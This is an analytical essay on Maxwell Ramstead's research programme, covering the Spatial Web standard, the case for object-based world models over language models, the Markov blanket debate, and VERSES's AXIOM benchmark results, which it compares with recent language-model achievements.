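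The protocol might also help agents that repeat each other's reports avoid counting one observation several times. Content Engine LLC's *Global Standards Organizations Collaborate On Governance and Interoperability Standards* reported that when the working group began in July 2021, the Spatial Web Foundation promised specifications that would record where data came from and what had happened to it since. With such a record, an agent could recognise evidence it had already counted. But a credential can only establish who sent a message and what the sender is allowed to do, so an agent with harmful aims could still hold a valid one.

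The Foundation had more influence over the standard than Ramstead did. It wrote the base document, which is identical to the text IEEE's board approved on May 28, 2025. Gabriel René, then chief executive of VERSES, chaired the working group. Ramstead co-signed the white paper's call for such a protocol, and he and his co-authors on the explainability paper disclosed that they contributed to the group. He had moved to Noumenal Labs by the time the board approved the standard.

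Much of the work remained at that point. An announcement titled *IEEE Spatial Web Standard Approved* lists six components. Implementation standards for five of them, including the modelling language and the transaction protocol, were still in development, and a recommended practice for the sixth, governance, was yet to come. It is hard to tell how far this work has progressed. IEEE's page for the standard lists no active projects for the working group, but it also omits the approved standard from the group's work, so the page may be incomplete. In February 2026 IEEE's calendar for the group had no upcoming events. Approval also doesn't show whether anyone uses the standard.

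VERSES's *Spatial Web Standards Approval* compared the Spatial Web to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The comparison works for connecting devices but not for governing them. A laptop that ignores the Wi-Fi standard can't connect, but a drone that ignores the Spatial Web can still fly. A hospital could refuse to deal with the drone, but only a law could ground it. Friston and colleagues accept that their design doesn't remove the dangers of biased AI in societies with existing hierarchies of power. They say these concerns "cannot be resolved through narrowly technical means" and will probably require some combination of social policies, government regulation and ethical norms. They don't say which regulations they have in mind.

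### Ramstead on risk and regulation

Ramstead put his name to that statement, but he has also described himself as "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of faster technological progress. Guillaume Verdon, who now runs the chip company Extropic, became known for it online as Based Beff Jezos, according to Briefly's *Extropic Aims to Disrupt the Data Center Bonanza*. Someone who wants faster progress can still want rules about bias or who controls a network, so the label doesn't necessarily mean that Ramstead opposes AI regulation, though people often read it that way.

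In their 2025 white paper for Noumenal Labs, Ramstead and colleagues say that research should aim for machines that help people understand the world and act in it, without replacing them. That aim fits both the earlier plan for networks in which people take part and a wish to build such machines quickly. But it is an aim for designers, and we can't infer from it what Ramstead would want governments to do about a company that ignored it.

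## Why does Ramstead reject language models as a foundation, and has he been right?

Ramstead thinks a machine has to represent the world much as people do if it is to help them understand it. In the Noumenal Labs white paper, he and his colleagues argue that language models don't. They call these systems "word models" because training maps all their data, including images, onto words. They want grounded world models instead, which represent physical objects and how they affect one another.

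They have several complaints about language. Most species manage without it. People's explanations of their own behaviour are among the least reliable data psychologists collect. Words are "at least three degrees removed" from reality, and science progressed only once people had invented a more precise, mathematical language. These complaints seem weaker than the conclusion. People can be poor at explaining themselves and still write informatively about bridges or elephants, and mathematics is also a written language, which language models learn too.

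The case for an alternative starts from evolution. Brains evolved among objects that fall, roll and block one another, so the white paper suggests that human thought began with simple physical models, which brains later reused and recombined. Infants have good intuitions about physics, and adults explain curved space-time by comparing it to a rubber sheet with a heavy ball on it. Ramstead and his co-authors conclude that designers should build machine intelligence from models of objects rather than from artificial neurons.

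Such models would have to combine easily. Among 100 kinds of object there are 4,950 pairs of different kinds, and a system that learned each pair separately couldn't predict how two kinds it had never seen together would interact. Mechanics avoids this problem by describing every interaction in terms of forces. If the object models shared a similar common format, 100 of them would be enough to predict what happens when any two objects meet. Under the white paper's proposal, agents would also behave like scientists, choosing the interventions that best test their ideas about what causes what.

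The white paper calls this common grounding "a prerequisite for authentic alignment". It would not be enough for alignment, since the poacher in the dark room has the same idea of an elephant as you do and still wants to kill it. The argument from evolution also has a gap. Brains do all of this with neurons, so even if thought consists of object models, an artificial neural network might learn them from suitable data. The white paper reports no experiment that would show whether designers have to build them in.

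### Acting with a goal

Ramstead was also last author of *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023), a VERSES paper that denies that many neural networks have a certain kind of agency. It distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. A thermostat's behaviour is merely reactive. "Sentient" behaviour, which the paper suggests insects may show, involves planning by predicting what one will observe after acting. Intentional behaviour aims at a particular end state, possibly many steps away.

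To model intention, they add a term to the expected free energy $G$ of each plan $u$:

$$P(u) = \sigma(-G - H)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities, and $H$ penalises plans that lead to dead ends. To find these, the agent works backwards from the goal. It lists every state from which it could reach the goal in one move, then every state from which it could reach those in one move, and continues until the list includes its current state. It then avoids any move that leads off the list.

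One simulation imitated a 2022 experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to play the video game Pong. The simulated agent got no reward for hitting the ball, but a miss brought random noise. The agent learned that misses made its input unpredictable, and avoided them. On a board of 5 by 6 squares, it managed rallies of up to seven hits. On a wider, lower board it managed four at most, because it didn't look far enough ahead to move the paddle in time. Once it had the goal of hitting the ball, it played fluently after about three minutes of simulated time.

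They also tried a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about rearranging balls on three pegs. The agent with a goal solved all 100 problems. An agent that only preferred the look of the finished arrangement solved none of the problems that needed more than four moves, although both agents looked just one step ahead when scoring plans.

This is a neat way to plan with little computation, but the puzzle had only 360 arrangements, and an ordinary search would solve it too. The method also has to be given the possible moves from each state, and the authors set its goals by hand. They say that reinforcement learning can't explain sentient or intentional behaviour, but they compared active inference agents only with each other. They also write that an "unexplainable neural network" could not act intentionally "by definition", since it has no precise model of hidden states. We can't learn from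 a definition whether a language model that completes a day's programming lacks anything it needs.

### Must whatever persists model its environment?

The white paper's case against language models rests on the free energy principle's premise that anything that continues to exist in an environment "must come to represent or model that environment". The paper presents this as a result of information theory, not speculation. The derivation depends on Markov blankets, the statistical boundaries between things and their surroundings, and philosophers disagree about what these are.

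In statistics, where Judea Pearl introduced the term, a Markov blanket belongs to a model that somebody has made of a system. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that writers on the free energy principle have turned it into a physical boundary, such as the edge of an organism or a mind. They call the two ideas "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets", and compare confusing them to mistaking a map for the territory. Pearl's idea can't support conclusions about where minds end without added philosophical premises, and the conclusions then rest on those premises.

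The journal published thirty-five commentaries alongside *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021). Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, objected to the paper's sharp division between blankets as tools and blankets as real features of the world, and proposed a continuum instead.

Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, compares the free energy principle to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which first described chemical reactions and later the rise and fall of predators and prey in the Adriatic. The equations are neither true nor false until someone says what they stand for. Andrews thinks the same is true of the principle, and that critics are therefore wrong to demand that it be falsifiable.

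Ramstead and two regular collaborators, Sakthivadivel and Friston, answered in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) that the principle describes a system *as if* it were estimating the state of its surroundings. A scientist can describe a cell as carrying a map without confusing their own map with the cell. They accept that nobody could falsify the principle, and that the specific model of a given system provides most of the explanation. In a later restatement, *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024), they grant that someone using the principle could still mistake the map for the territory.

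This seems a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't give the white paper a reason to favour object models over language models. The "as if" description fits even a rock, so we can't infer from "must model" what is inside a brain, let alone that a brain contains models of objects. A language model also persists, in surroundings that consist largely of text and users, so by the same reasoning it already models them. The white paper therefore has to rely on the empirical claim that machines which learn among physical objects will understand people's world better than machines which learn from text. That may well be true, but it needs separate evidence.

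A recent simulation also casts doubt on how much we can learn about things from the blankets that surround them. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated a chemical reaction that forms spots which grow, divide, compete for raw material and die. Knowing a blanket's state should remove the dependence between inside and outside, but when Pearson treated the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge as the blanket, the dependence rose from 0.075 to 0.130 nats (a unit of information). The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so if you know the flow, measuring one side helps you work out the other.

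Accounting for the concentrations at the edge removed only about a fifth of the dependence. A band of surroundings about as thick as the spot's radius separated inside from outside, but a thinner band did the same for empty patches of equal size. So in this system, having a blanket doesn't distinguish a thing that persists from a patch of background. Pearson tested one chemical system using simple averages at single moments, so the test doesn't cover blankets defined over whole histories, the definition Ramstead now prefers.

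### Finding objects without being told where they are

To reason in terms of objects, a machine needs a way to find them. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that labels every element of a system, at every moment, as part of an object, its boundary or its surroundings. The labels can change, so the algorithm can treat a flame travelling along a fuse as a single object, even though it burns different fuel at each point. An element can't pass from object to surroundings without first joining the boundary.

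A system has a huge number of possible blankets, and the free energy principle alone doesn't determine which of them mark real objects. Beck and Ramstead choose the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system, and they acknowledge that this preference for simplicity comes from outside the principle. They add that a good label is useful for prediction and needn't have any metaphysical significance, which puts them closer to Bruineberg and colleagues on this point than the dispute might suggest.

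They tried the algorithm on four simulated systems:

- **Newton's cradle**, a row of five hanging balls that pass on each other's momentum. The algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the surroundings, with the boundary appearing briefly at each collision. An older method that used fixed labels always picked out the middle ball.
- **A burning fuse.** The algorithm labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary.
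- **The Lorenz attractor**, a point that loops chaotically around two centres. One set of loops became the object, the other the surroundings, and the crossings between them the boundary.
- **A simulated cell.** Given room for eleven objects, the algorithm used five, for successive forms of the membrane and nucleus and for the initial disorder.

For each system, Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times and reported the run that scored best on a bound on the model evidence. Other runs on the fuse sometimes labelled the burnt part as the object. They judged the labels mostly by whether they looked sensible. They also say the algorithm "cannot be relied upon for prediction", because it treats complicated motion as simple motion plus noise. Prediction is one of the two basic functions that the Noumenal white paper assigns to any model. The demonstrations show that blankets can describe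 flames, which critics had denied, but they don't settle what such a description implies.

Beck and Ramstead also mention that their procedure, when written as a neural network, becomes a variation on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The two approaches may therefore differ less than the slogan about neurons implies.

### AXIOM's ten games

The best test of an agent built from object models comes from VERSES. Ramstead had left by then and seems to have had no direct part in it, although *AXIOM* (2025) cites his paper with Beck and thanks Beck for discussions. AXIOM learns to play simple video games from pixels. One part of its model groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types. A third learns patterns of motion such as falling or bouncing, and a fourth learns what makes an object switch patterns, such as a collision or the player's move.

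Each part grows as needed. Let $\ell_c$ measure how well an existing component $c$ predicts a new observation $y$, and let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that a blank component would give it. AXIOM adds a component when

$$\max_c \ell_c < \ln p_0(y) + \ln \alpha$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes it readier to grow. Every 500 frames it also tries to merge components of the fourth part. After losing points when a ball hits the floor in several places, it can merge those events into a general rule about the floor.

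VERSES compared AXIOM with two neural-network systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games of its own design. Each system had 10,000 steps per game, and the scores are averages over ten runs:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
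| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

By these averages, AXIOM was ahead in six games, level with the better rival in two, and behind both in Cross and Drive, although *AXIOM* reports that it was ahead or level in every game. Some of the leads were large, and AXIOM used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, against 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It also updated its model much faster. But it has to plan, which BBF doesn't, and with planning included it took roughly 270 to 550 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF.

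The last column is awkward for active inference because AXIOM scored higher on average in eight of the ten games without the information term, which makes an agent seek information. Without that term, it also beat both rivals in nine games. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and a score totalled over 10,000 steps penalises an agent for time spent exploring. Still, AXIOM's advantage seems to come from its assumptions about objects, which a reinforcement learner could use too.

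AXIOM's designers put those assumptions about objects in by hand and acknowledge this as a limitation. They also built the games around objects that follow smooth paths and rarely interact, which suits the model. BBF and DreamerV3 improved with longer training on games where they had seemed to play at random. The experiment is good evidence that the right assumptions about objects let a model learn from much less data, but it doesn't show that AXIOM can cope with a messy kitchen, or even with Minecraft, which its designers leave to future work.

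### From physics discovery to solar farms

Noumenal Labs plans to bring object models to robots through a "marketplace of models", where developers could combine and deploy specialised components instead of using a single large model for everything. When it launched, it advertised work on discovering physical laws from data, and in March 2025 it published a post about machines that reason by analogy. The white paper also suggested making video game assets from recordings of real objects and looking for causes in financial data.

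The company's later plans are more concrete. In an undated profile, Noumenal Labs describes collecting training data through teleoperation, in which people control robots remotely. Its first commercial partnership is to build a robot that manages vegetation on solar farms in Texas, and it had raised $1.4 million. Huembeli, a founding research engineer, describes the current work as combining probabilistic modelling, physics and AI so that robots can adapt to the real world. A solar farm would be a fair test of the grounding argument, since cutting plants without hitting panels requires knowing where things are and how they move. The profile gives no results from the robots.

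### Language-based systems in late 2026

Meanwhile, systems that grew out of next-word prediction have produced new knowledge. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (November 2026) describes an AI disproof that OpenAI released that month. The conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the disproof.

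The white paper says that a superintelligence able to extend our understanding of the human world must be "properly grounded". If that means a system needs object models before it can discover anything, the disproof is strong evidence against the claim. Intuitions about rolling balls don't help much with shapes in many dimensions. Ramstead could reply that mathematics needs no experiments, and that a proof checker can catch mistakes far more easily than a robot can by colliding with things. That reply would limit his claim to knowledge of the physical world.

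The term "word models" also fits less well than it did. Current models train on images as well as text, and they learn partly by acting, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting what fails. The white paper already addresses images, arguing that such systems still map everything onto words. But acting and seeing the result is a large part of what it recommends, and developers have added this to neural networks without building them from object models.

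The errors these systems still make support the grounding argument better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text. This is roughly what one would expect of systems grounded more in text than in the physical world.

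It doesn't prove that, because the models might need more or better visual training. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the 73% doesn't measure how often models misread pictures in ordinary use. AXIOM's results can't show whether object models would do better, because its designers gave the games plain, single-colour shapes to keep perception easy.
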